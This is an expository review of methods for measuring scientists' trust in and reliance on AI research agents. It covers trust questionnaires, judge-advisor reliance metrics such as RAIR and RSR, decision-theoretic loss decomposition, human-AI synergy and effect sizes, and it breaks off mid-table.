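Many researchers write a single question instead of using a scale. This is quick, but they can't check whether the answer is consistent with answers to similar questions, and one ambiguous word can affect the whole result.

In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) used such a question to evaluate CoSLR, a system they built for systematic literature reviews. These reviews have a documented search and explicit rules for including studies. CoSLR's AI agents draft the research questions, search terms and final report, while the user has to approve the search, select the papers and validate the report. Islam and colleagues wanted to know whether people would use these checkpoints to verify the output or just click through them.

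The 63 participants, mainly students and researchers in software engineering, watched a tutorial, tried the system for about 15 minutes and completed a questionnaire. In one question, they rated how far they trusted the generated summaries and reports "without additional human checking", from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

| Answer | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19 | 30.2% |
| 3 | 22 | 34.9% |
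| 4 or 5 | 22 | 34.9% |

The average was 3.02, but opinions varied widely, and about a third of the participants reported high trust in unchecked output after 15 minutes. With only 63 participants, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from roughly 23% to 47%, and the use of volunteers adds further uncertainty. High trust was less common among those who identified as researchers (30%) than among the others (43.5%), but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

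Islam and colleagues interpret a 4 or 5 as willingness to accept unverified output. That is a fair reading, and a worrying result for a system that depends on human checks. But no participant completed a full review, and the study did not observe how anyone checked, so it can't show whether participants would act on that willingness. They gave their ratings after a short trial, and may check more carefully than those ratings suggest when the output is for their own thesis, or less carefully the night before a deadline.

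The wording is also ambiguous. Participants had just used a system with compulsory checkpoints, so some may have taken "additional" to mean any checking beyond those. The study did not measure the accuracy of the summaries, so its results can't show whether a rating of 4 was too high.

Participants who gave higher trust ratings tended to expect larger time savings (correlation 0.30), although none of them had finished a review. Islam and colleagues suspect that the answers about time partly reflect a general attitude toward AI. The trust ratings could partly reflect it too.

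Asking people how much they relied on an AI, instead of how much they trust it, may not solve the problem. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) reports that students who used ChatGPT without a prompt to reflect tended to underestimate its influence on their answers. This is plausible, but the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It states that these students' final answers matched ChatGPT's in 59% of cases, while its figures for accuracy and accepted errors imply a match rate of at least 80%.

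### What makes researchers lose trust

Interviews and observation can explain why scientists give the trust ratings they do. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 researchers who said aloud what they were thinking while they worked with AI. Most were doctoral students, in fields from astrophysics to the history of industrial labour. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, they explored a topic with an AI tool of their choice and then used two literature tools, Research Rabbit and Elicit.

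Seven of the 15 participants objected to the AI tools' confident tone, which stayed the same whether or not a question had a clear answer. One had given up on the tools after repeatedly getting confident answers that didn't address his question. Nine complained that they couldn't see where information came from or why a tool had selected certain papers. Seven raised concerns about invented or misattributed material. A neuroscience student described a citation that was probably real but was unrelated to the point it was supposed to support.

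Errors reduced confidence, and seven participants also lost confidence when the output was too generic to be useful, even if it was accurate. Eleven of the 15 participants had to keep re-establishing their trust by checking the output.

Ten participants responded by limiting AI to low-stakes tasks, such as getting an overview of a field, and did the deeper analysis themselves. This is sensible, but an error in a low-stakes task can still matter later. A background summary could easily cite a mouse experiment for the claim that a drug slows memory loss in patients. If the scientist never checks the source, the claim may end up supporting her main argument. Some participants then read the papers themselves, which would give them a chance to notice such errors.

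Fifteen people are too few to estimate how common these reactions are, and having to explain their thinking may have made the participants more careful than usual. The study documents the faults that researchers noticed, but it did not check their judgements against a record of which outputs were correct, so it cannot show how many faults they missed.

### Asking people whether their trust is justified

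Some researchers try to measure calibration by asking users whether they trust a system the right amount. For *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea. Each chose a system they had used and rated statements about it from 1 to 5. Three statements covered "trust calibration", or whether users believed that their trust matched the system's performance and that they could judge when to trust it.

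People who trusted their system more also believed more strongly that their trust was well calibrated. The standardised coefficient was 0.631, so someone whose trust was one standard deviation higher tended to score about 0.63 standard deviations higher on perceived calibration.

Actual calibration wouldn't generally rise steadily with trust. If an agent is right 80% of the time, a user's calibration improves as their expectation of its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, and worsens if they expect more than that. A steady increase would make sense if most of the 342 users trusted their systems too little, but the survey did not measure the systems' accuracy or record which ones people chose. Rehman acknowledges that users may simply have been confident in their own trust, even when it was excessive.

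The two scientists from the previous section show why asking scientists how much they trust the output fails for fluent errors. The careful scientist expected 50 of the 100 claims to be right. Suppose the quick reader expected 95. Each compares her expectation with the number of claims she accepted, because that is her only record.

| | Quick reader | Careful scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Claims she expected to be right | 95 | 50 |
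| Claims she accepted | 94 | 78 |
| Mismatch she can see | 1 | 28 |
| Claims that were right | 80 | 80 |
| Actual mismatch | 15 | 30 |

If evaluators ask the quick reader whether her trust matches the agent's reliability, she will sincerely say yes. She accepted 16 wrong claims and counts each one as a success for the agent, so the errors she missed support both her trust and her belief that it is justified. The careful scientist will say that she trusted the agent too little. She is right, and she knows it because she found 18 of the 20 errors.

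The quick reader therefore scores much better on perceived calibration. Adding similar questions wouldn't help, because she would answer them from the same mistaken record. She needs information from outside her own judgement. Rehman suggests that organisations periodically show users cases in which the AI was wrong.

### What trust questionnaires are good for

Trust scores are most useful when evaluators want to know about the attitude itself.

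Trust scores can help predict adoption. McGrath and colleagues combined them with age, gender, education, general attitudes to people and machines, and the quality of the system described. Together these factors explained 70% to 88% of the variation in people's stated intentions to follow the system's recommendations, and trust was usually the strongest predictor. The link between trust and intention is probably somewhat inflated, because people rated "I can trust the system" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" within minutes of each other. Still, a laboratory about to pay for a research agent would want to know whether its scientists intend to use it.

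Questionnaires can also reveal reasons for refusal, especially if they measure distrust separately and leave space for comments. CoSLR's users asked for more databases and clearer links between the generated text and the papers behind it. Developers can act on these requests, but they can learn little about what to improve from an average of 3.02.

Finally, evaluators can track changes in trust by repeating the same short scale. Suppose the quick reader rates her trust at 6 out of 7, and evaluators then show her the 16 errors in her draft. A drop to 4 would suggest that she takes the evidence seriously. If all 16 errors were in citations, evaluators could ask about her trust in citations and calculations separately. Equal drops in both might mean she had become suspicious of everything, including work the agent does well.

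### Asking about a specific result

The checklist in *Trust in automated vehicles* advises researchers to define exactly what respondents are supposed to trust and to keep a scale's original wording where possible. These recommendations conflict here because the standard statements refer to "the system", while a scientist's trust may vary from claim to claim. To follow both, evaluators can use an established scale once, unchanged, for comparison with other studies, and write separate questions about individual results.

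| General question | More specific question | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Can you trust the system? | Would you cite this claim about the drug in your next paper? | Names the result and what she would do with it |
| Do you trust the summary without checking? | Did you open the paper cited for this claim? | Names an act that evaluators can compare with observation |
| Is the system reliable? | How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that the cited paper reports a trial in patients? | Has an answer that evaluators can score |
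| Does your trust match the system's performance? | How many of these 20 claims do you expect to be wrong? | Allows comparison with the real number |
| Are you wary of the system? | Which step of this proof, if any, would you check before using it? | Shows where her doubt lies |

Each question should cover one thing. "Did you check the data and the code?" is hard to answer for someone who checked only the code. Questions about what scientists have done are usually better than questions about what they would do, though they may still misremember or exaggerate.

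The timing of the questions also matters, because a scientist who has just read "Did you open the cited paper?" may well open the next one. Evaluators can avoid this by waiting until she has made all her decisions, though she will have forgotten some of what she did by then.

New questions also need a trial run. Before their main test, Kopka and colleagues had ten experts judge whether each item was relevant and 30 members of the public judge whether it was clear. For a smaller evaluation, researchers could ask a few scientists in the field to explain each question in their own words.

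If evaluators collect a trust rating for each claim, they can compare the average for right claims with the average for wrong ones. Suppose two scientists rate the same 100 claims out of 7, and 80 of the claims are right. One reads quickly and gives the right claims an average of 6.1 and the wrong ones 5.8. The other reads carefully and gives them 5.9 and 2.4. The quick reader's overall average is higher, at 6.0 against 5.2, but her ratings of right and wrong claims differ by only 0.3 points, compared with 3.5 for the careful reader.

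## Measuring whether scientists accept right results and reject wrong ones

A trust rating is an opinion, even when it covers a single claim. But the content of the quick reader's paper depends on which claims she accepts. Evaluators can observe directly which ones she accepts and, if they know which are right, score her decisions.

Counting how many right and wrong claims a scientist accepts and rejects measures the outcome, but not what the agent contributed to it. To measure the agent's contribution, evaluators also need to know what the scientist thought before she saw the report.

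### Judging every case twice

Most recent studies measure whether people accept right answers and reject wrong ones by having them judge each case twice, once alone and once after seeing the AI's answer. The protocol comes from research on how people take advice from one another, where it is called the judge-advisor system and the "judge" is the person who decides.

Suppose an agent's report makes 100 claims, and a scientist in the field answers a yes-or-no question about each one, such as whether a drug slows memory loss in patients or whether a treatment lowers the concentration of a protein. The agent is right on 80 and wrong on 20. Each question has only two possible answers, so when the scientist and the agent disagree, exactly one of them is right.

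Alone, he is right on 60 of the 80 claims that the agent gets right and on 10 of the 20 that it gets wrong, so his accuracy is 70%. After seeing the agent's answers, he changes an answer only when the agent disagrees with him. He corrects 16 of his 20 mistakes on the claims the agent gets right, but gives up 6 of his 10 right answers on the claims it gets wrong. He is now right on 76 of the claims the agent gets right and 4 of those it gets wrong, so his accuracy rises to 80%.

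The scientist's answers and the agent's form the eight combinations of right and wrong described earlier. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three ways of classifying these combinations. The table applies all three to the scientist's answers.

| First answer | Agent | Final answer | Claims | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
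|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 16 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 4 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
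| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

Ten of the 22 studies take the traditional view, which ignores the scientist's first answer. On this view, he over-relies on the AI when he accepts 16 of the 20 wrong claims (80%) and under-relies on it when he rejects 4 of the 80 right ones (5%). An advantage for research is that evaluators can calculate both rates even if nobody recorded a first answer. But the rates can't show that he already believed 10 of the 16 wrong claims he accepted.

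Even familiar terms like over-reliance can have more than one definition. In their list of formulas, Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of right first answers that people change to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by the number of initial disagreements. By that formula, the scientist's over-reliance is 6/30, or 20%, instead of 80%.

The appropriateness view, also found in ten studies, counts only the 30 claims on which the scientist and the agent first disagreed. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* and gave two reasons for leaving out the other 70, on which the two agreed. If the scientist's first answer, the agent's answer and the scientist's final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether he relied on the agent or on himself. If he abandons an answer that the agent has confirmed, he is relying on neither.

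The dominance view measures whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) separates harmful influence (automation bias) from helpful influence (algorithm appreciation) and illustrates its methods with four medical case studies. In the example, the agent's influence helped on 16 claims and harmed on 6. The label "beneficial over-reliance" means that the scientist rightly gave up his own answer, which most researchers wouldn't call over-reliance. Only two of the 22 studies take this view, although it keeps all eight combinations, and evaluators who record them can calculate any of the other measures later.

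### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues summarise the disagreements in two ratios. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of a person's mistakes that they correct when the AI is right:

RAIR = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice = 16 / 20 = 0.80.

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right answers that they keep when the AI is wrong:

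RSR = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice = 4 / 10 = 0.40.

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Comparing the scientist with a stubborn colleague who starts from the same 100 answers shows what they add. The colleague changes her mind only 10 times, each time from a wrong answer to a right one, and keeps all 10 right answers that the agent contradicts. The next table also includes switch fraction and accuracy after disagreement, two measures for which *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives formulas.

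| Measure | Persuadable scientist | Stubborn scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Final agreement with the agent | 92% | 80% |
| Switch fraction (disagreements on which they adopt the agent's answer) | 22/30 = 73% | 10/30 = 33% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | 20/30 = 67% | 20/30 = 67% |
| RAIR | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| RSR | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Wrong claims accepted | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
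| Right claims rejected | 4 of 80 | 10 of 80 |

Both scientists went from 70% to 80% accuracy, so a study that reported only the two accuracy measures would show no difference between them. But if a false claim in a paper does as much damage as three missed true ones, the persuadable scientist's mistakes do 3 × 16 + 4 = 52 units of damage and the stubborn scientist's do 3 × 10 + 10 = 40.

Agreement shows that the persuadable scientist follows the agent more, but it is a poor measure of the agent's influence because he already agreed with it on 70 claims before he saw its answers. It also doesn't show whether he was wise to follow the agent, since someone who accepted every answer would score 100%.

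RAIR and RSR show how the two scientists differ. He accepts correction readily but is easily misled, while she resists wrong advice but rejects half of the advice that would have corrected her mistakes. If developers made the agent's writing so persuasive that he always followed its advice, his RAIR would rise to 1.00 and his RSR would fall to 0. His accuracy would stay at 80%, but he would accept all 20 wrong claims. Readers of a study that reported RAIR and accuracy without RSR would see this as an improvement.

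However, RSR covers only the 10 wrong claims on which the scientist was right at first, and leaves out the 10 on which he and the agent were both wrong. The stubborn scientist therefore has a perfect RSR of 1.00 even though he accepts half of the agent's errors. These shared errors may be the hardest to catch in research, because readers have no reason to open the cited paper when a fluent claim matches what they already believe. Evaluators who report RSR should report the number of shared errors alongside it.

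The ratio can also rest on very few cases. With only 10 claims in the denominator, an RSR of 0.40 is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 69%. The problem gets worse as agents improve, because they make fewer wrong claims for anyone to resist.

### Following more often or choosing better

The persuadable scientist gained partly because the agent is more accurate than he is. Suppose he had still adopted the agent's answer in 22 of the 30 disagreements, but had picked those 22 at random. On average, he would have corrected about 14.7 of his 20 mistakes in those disagreements, lost about 7.3 of his 10 right answers, and ended at 77.3% accuracy. So 7.3 of the 10 percentage points he gained come from following a more accurate source, and only 2.7 come from choosing when to follow it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers often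 confuse how people rely on an AI with how good their decisions are.

Someone who switches at the same rate whether the advice is right or wrong has a RAIR and an RSR that add up to 1. For example, always switching gives a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and never switching gives the reverse. The persuadable scientist's ratios add up to 1.20 and the stubborn scientist's to 1.50, so both choose better than chance.

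Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant judged 16 reviews twice, and half of the participants also saw the words that had most influenced the AI's answer.

| | AI's answer only | Answer with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Sum | 101.5% | 108.4% |
| Accuracy alone | 55.5% | 53.9% |
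| Accuracy with AI | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Schemmer and colleagues interpret the RSR of 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same people kept about 70% of their wrong answers when the AI was right, so they seem to have kept most of their first answers regardless of the advice. Without the AI, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so many of the right answers they kept were probably lucky. The highlighted words raised RAIR without significantly lowering RSR, which is more hopeful, though that rise was only just significant.

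Explanations don't always work this way. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case, and lowered RSR compared with no explanation, but the sizes of both effects were very uncertain. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations made people follow the AI more, and the study found no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

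*Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation of wrong advice leads people to trust the advice more. The paradox is a concern for research agents because they explain everything at length, so a fluent error usually comes with a persuasive explanation.

### Separating too much reliance from poor judgement

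RAIR and RSR don't show how much of a scientist's loss comes from following the agent too often and how much comes from following it on the wrong claims. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two losses by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. The calculation for the persuadable scientist has four steps.

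1. Find the reliance level, the share of disagreements on which he goes with the agent. It is 22/30, or 73%.
2. Find the baseline, the score from always following whichever source is better on average. The agent scores 80 and he scores 70 alone, so the baseline is 80.
3. Find the benchmark, the best score anyone could reach by choosing between his answer and the agent's on each claim. They are both wrong on 10 claims, so it is at most 90.
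4. Find the best score for someone who follows the agent exactly as often as he does. Such a person would follow it on the 20 disagreements where it is right and, having to follow it 22 times, on 2 where it is wrong. The score is 88.

The gap between 90 and 88 comes from following the agent too often, and the gap between 88 and his actual 80 from following it on the wrong claims. Guo and colleagues divide both by the possible gain over the baseline, here 90 − 80 = 10:

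reliance loss = (90 − 88) / 10 = 0.2

discrimination loss = (88 − 80) / 10 = 0.8.

His losses add up to 1, so he did no better than if he had followed the agent every time. The stubborn scientist's losses also add up to 1, but her reliance loss is 1.0 and her discrimination loss is 0. She followed the agent on only 10 disagreements, and nobody who followed it that rarely could have scored more than 80. Telling her how accurate the agent is might help a great deal. He could gain at most 2 more right answers by relying on the agent slightly less, but could gain 8 by learning to recognise its errors.

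Guo and colleagues also object to judging reliance by how each case turns out. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time and a scientist follows it on a question where she has no better information. If the claim is one of the 5% that are wrong, her choice counts as over-reliance under the traditional view, although it was reasonable. Not blaming her seems fair, but her paper still contains a false claim, so evaluators also need to count accepted errors. The framework also treats her information as fixed. In research she can often get more by opening the cited paper or rerunning the code, and choosing not to do so may be the real mistake.

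The benchmark is the hardest part to estimate. A benchmark of 90 is right only if an ideal reader could choose correctly every time from the available information, which is unrealistic for fluent errors. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower bound, sorting the cases into broad groups for the lower one. Suppose that 18 of the 30 disagreements concern calculations, where the agent is right on 16, and 12 concern citations, where it is right on 4. A reader who knows only this should follow the agent on calculations and his own judgment on citations, which gives 60 + 16 + 8 = 84. With this benchmark, the persuadable scientist's reliance loss rises to about 0.33 and his discrimination loss falls to about 0.67, so discrimination is still the bigger problem, but by a smaller margin.

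Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments, and it changed the interpretation of each.

- Lai and Tan had people look for fake hotel reviews with an AI that was much better at the task than they were. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from the human answers, so the experiment was poorly suited to showing that people and AI can do better together.
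- Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from a law school admission test and an AI of about their own accuracy. They suspected that explanations had failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than was ideal, but this cost them little. Most of the loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions.
- Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately and others answered first. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy. In the new analysis, those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss.

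The result from Fogliato's data suggests that answering first brings people closer to the right level of reliance. If so, a study that uses the two-step protocol will probably make scientists look better than they would in ordinary work, where they read the agent's answer straight away.

### Novices and experts

The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed are weak evidence about scientists. From 729 search results, they kept the 22 peer-reviewed studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Twenty of the 22 used novices, mostly online crowd workers. Twenty of the 22 used the two-step protocol, at least in part, and seven simulated the AI with answers the researchers had prepared. The tasks included identifying birds, approving loans and completing mazes. Nearly half of the studies gave people tasks unrelated to their expertise.

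Results were mixed even within this narrow range. Second opinions and measures that made people think before accepting an answer tended to help, while most kinds of explanation had no clear effect. Raees and Papangelis also note that the studies examined over-reliance more than under-reliance.

The experts in one study had almost the opposite problem. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) tested 223 dermatologists with an average of more than 15 years of experience. Each dermatologist looked at 24 sets of images of skin lesions and rated each set on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign". They then saw a simulated AI's answer and could move the slider again. The researchers had told them the AI was 80% accurate, and made it wrong in 5 of the 24 cases.

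| Who was right at first | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2,853 | 2,847 | 6 |
| Only the AI | 1,384 | 139 | 1,245 |
| Only the dermatologist | 569 | 487 | 82 |
| Neither | 546 | 3 | 543 |

The dermatologists corrected their mistake in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right (RAIR, 10.04%). They kept their answer in 487 of the 569 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong (RSR, 85.6%). Their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65%, whereas following the AI every time would have raised it to 79%.

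The high RSR doesn't show that the dermatologists were good at spotting the AI's errors, because the two ratios add up to 95.6%, slightly less than someone would get by switching at random. On a separate measure, people moved their sliders further toward right advice than toward wrong advice, but the difference was tiny. The ratios also leave out cases in which neither the dermatologist nor the AI was right at first. With those cases included, the dermatologists gave a wrong final answer in 625 of the 1,115 cases where the AI was wrong, or 56%.

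The method of Guo and colleagues, applied to the combined counts, gives a rough estimate of why the dermatologists fell short. An ideal choice between the two answers would have reached about 90% accuracy, 25 points more than they achieved. They lost about 22 of those points by following the AI too rarely and only 3 by following it in the wrong cases.

The scoring may explain some of this. Küper and colleagues counted a final position of 41 to 60 on the 100-point slider as wrong for every lesion. A dermatologist who moved from 20 to 50 on a malignant lesion had responded to the AI, but the change didn't count toward RAIR. The dermatologists also saw no explanations or patient histories, and the only evidence they had of the AI's accuracy was what the researchers told them. A specialist might reasonably doubt a claim like that about an unfamiliar system.

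Dermatologists who trusted the AI more followed it more often both when it was right (higher RAIR) and when it was wrong (lower RSR). The effect was modest. The paper states that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in RAIR, but the test statistic it reports corresponds to only about 6%. More experienced dermatologists trusted and followed the AI less, but they gained about as little from it as early-career dermatologists did.

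Scientists may therefore trust an agent too little as well as too much. A specialist who reads an agent's claims about her own subject may reject useful corrections, as the dermatologists did. She may behave more like a novice when the agent reports on a neighbouring field, where she has no firm opinion to defend. Evaluators should test both situations and report the results separately.

### When there is no first answer

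The two-step protocol needs a first answer, which scientists often don't have. Forcing them to guess produces answers that mean little, and letting them say "don't know" creates a scoring problem.

Suppose another scientist has a view on only 30 of the 100 claims. The agent is right on 24 of these and wrong on 6. She corrects 3 of her 6 mistakes and keeps 2 of her 3 right answers, so her RAIR is 0.50 and her RSR is 0.67. On the other 70 claims she answers "don't know" and then accepts whatever the agent says, which is right 56 times and wrong 14 times.

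If evaluators score "don't know" as a wrong first answer, the 56 right claims she accepted blindly count as corrected mistakes, and her RAIR rises to (3 + 56) / (6 + 56) = 0.95. The 14 wrong claims she accepted blindly count as cases in which both she and the agent were wrong. RSR leaves those cases out, so hers stays at 0.67, although she accepted 18 of the agent's 20 errors.

A better solution is to treat "no view" as a third kind of first answer. Evaluators can report RAIR and RSR for the 30 claims on which she had a view. For the other 70, they can simply report that she accepted all 56 right claims and all 14 wrong ones. They should also ask how sure she is of each first answer, which helps separate knowledge from luck.

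Another option is to estimate what the scientist would have done without the agent. *Offloading Score* (2026) simulates how a person would have carried out a task alone and calculates the fraction of the steps that the tool saved. This measures reliance without requiring evaluators to record the scientist's first answer, but it captures only effort saved, not whether the result is right. Evaluators could also give the same questions to a comparison group of scientists who work without the agent. That would show how often such scientists are right on their own, but not which of her answers the agent changed.

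### Long and partly right results

A report, proof or literature summary is rarely just right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers have developed these measures mostly for classification, where each case has one fixed answer, and have hardly studied measures for generative AI.

The most useful adaptation is to divide the AI's output into claims and score each one. Evaluators have to divide the output before they see which claims scientists accept, and each claim should be small enough to be right or wrong as a whole. "The treatment lowers the protein by 20%, as earlier trials found" contains two claims, one about the data and one about the literature.

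Claims can also depend on one another. If the agent mistook failed readings for zeros, reported a 20% fall as a result, and drew three conclusions from that fall, a scientist who trusts the analysis will accept four wrong claims because of one fault. Counting four separate failures would exaggerate how often she was misled, but counting only one would hide how many wrong claims she accepted, so it seems best to report both the number of faults she missed and the number of wrong claims that followed.

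Scientists revise claims as well as accepting and rejecting them. If she changes "slows memory loss in patients" to "slows memory loss in mice", she has relied on the agent for the reference and on herself for the correction. Evaluators can record revision as a separate action and score the final wording. For numerical claims they can use weight of advice, the measure of slider movement in the dermatologist study:

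weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

Suppose a scientist expects a protein's level to fall by 5%, the AI agent reports a fall of 20%, and she revises her estimate to 17%. The weight she gave the agent's result is (17 − 5) / (20 − 5) = 0.8, so she moved most of the way toward it. If the true change was zero, her error grew from 5 percentage points to 17. The formula doesn't include the true value, so evaluators have to report that error separately.

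Counting accepted and rejected claims leaves out some benefits of AI. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that measures of trust, reliance and task performance miss other kinds of value that AI can offer clinicians. A scientist might reject an agent's hypothesis and, while working out why it fails, think of a better one. Reliance measures would record only the correct rejection, so evaluators who want to judge an agent's overall usefulness need to ask about such cases.

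### Right conclusions with wrong reasons

In the measures so far, a claim is right if its conclusion is right, but research also depends on the support for the conclusion. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, note that few studies consider incorrect explanations for correct AI advice. They extended the appropriateness view to include whether the explanation is correct and tested it on a bird identification task. This distinction doubles the eight combinations to sixteen.

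*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people classified architectural styles with the help of written explanations. Incorrect explanations reduced the accuracy of people and AI together, and also made people worse at the task when they later worked alone. In another experiment, incorrect explanations lowered accuracy mainly among non-experts. In image tasks like these, people can partly make up for a bad explanation by looking at the picture, but a scientist reading about an experiment that an AI agent never ran has nothing comparable to check.

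Agreement may make the problem worse. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which concerns personal and moral advice, cites earlier research that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may examine its reasoning less closely. This pattern would matter a great deal in science. Suppose a mathematician who already believes a theorem is true accepts the proof that skips its hardest step. The mathematician needed a proof, and this one is incomplete. But if the theorem is true, the first answer, the agent's answer and the final answer are all right. The case then counts as appropriate reliance under the traditional view and as beneficial under the dominance view, and it isn't counted under the appropriateness view.

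Evaluators can deal with this by asking both whether each claim is true and whether the evidence in the report supports it. Suppose that 12 of the agent's 80 right claims have faulty support, such as a citation to the wrong paper, and that the persuadable scientist accepts 11 of these. If evaluators score only the conclusions, 16 of the 92 claims he accepted are faulty. If they also score the support, the number rises to 27, or 29%.

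## Choosing a measure of joint performance

The persuadable scientist improved from 70 correct judgements to 80 with the agent's help, but he would have done just as well by copying its answers.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of improvement. Augmentation means that a person and an AI together do better than the person alone. Synergy means that they do better than either alone. Measuring both requires testing the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

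augmentation = combined score − human score

synergy = combined score − the higher of the human score and the AI score

The table adds two tasks from an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss. Both tasks had the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging 100 claims (persuadable scientist) | 70% | 80% | 80% | +10 | 0 |
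| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

The AI raised people's scores more on the hotel review task than on the bird task, but people working with the AI outscored the AI alone only on the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong about it.

### What is lost without an AI-alone condition

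Suppose three laboratories each test a different agent, and in all three the scientists improve from 70 correct decisions to 80 when they use it. The agents alone would have scored 75, 80 and 90. Augmentation (the gain over the scientists alone) is +10 in every laboratory, but synergy (the gain over the scientists alone or the agent alone, whichever scores higher) is +5, 0 and −10. In the third laboratory, the scientists are overruling an agent that is more accurate than they are, which the laboratory can detect only by scoring the agent alone.

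Augmentation can also rise just because the agent improves. If the third agent reached 95 and the scientists using it reached 90, augmentation would double to +20, even though the scientists would still be losing 5 correct decisions by intervening.

Augmentation is still worth measuring. Vaccaro and colleagues mention legal, ethical and safety reasons for keeping a person in charge, and neither partner can do some tasks alone. Scientists also have to answer for what they publish, so a laboratory may never consider publishing an agent's report unchecked.

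Even so, the unchecked report is a useful baseline. Compared with accepting all 100 claims, the quick reader's checking added 2 correct decisions and the careful scientist's added 14. Evaluators who know which claims are correct can calculate this baseline without recruiting anyone.

Joint scores don't replace the reliance measures RAIR and RSR, because the persuadable scientist and his stubborn colleague have the same augmentation and synergy.

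### Hedges' g

Experiments on human-AI work measure accuracy, minutes, marks out of ten and much else. To average them, researchers convert each difference to a common scale, usually Hedges' g:

g = (average with AI − average without AI) / standard deviation × small-sample correction.

Suppose 20 scientists with an agent average 80 correct decisions each, 20 without it average 75, and the standard deviation in both groups is 10. The difference is 5 / 10 = 0.50 standard deviations. The small-sample correction is 1 − 3 / (4 × 38 − 1) = 0.98, where 38 is the number of scientists minus the number of groups, so Hedges' g is 0.49. If scores follow a bell curve, the average scientist with the agent does better than about 69% of those without it. When lower values are better, as with time or errors left in a paper, researchers reverse the sign of g.

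By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. But if the scientists' results had varied twice as much, the same five extra decisions would have given a g of only 0.25. Nor does g depend on what improved, so an agent that saves time and one that prevents false claims can have the same effect size.

### Average results across experiments

The largest synthesis so far is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update as new studies appear. The agents search for papers, screen abstracts, read full texts and extract the numbers. The published figures are from 26 October 2026.

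The agents started with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. They then followed citations forward and backward from every paper they included, which produced 15,495 records. Of these, 2,403 passed title and abstract screening, and 420 met all the criteria, which required a peer-reviewed experiment in English that compared people working with generative AI to people working alone. Many papers reported several outcomes or versions of the AI, so the 420 papers yielded 1,955 effect sizes. The statistical model allows for similarity among results from the same experiment.

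| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative |
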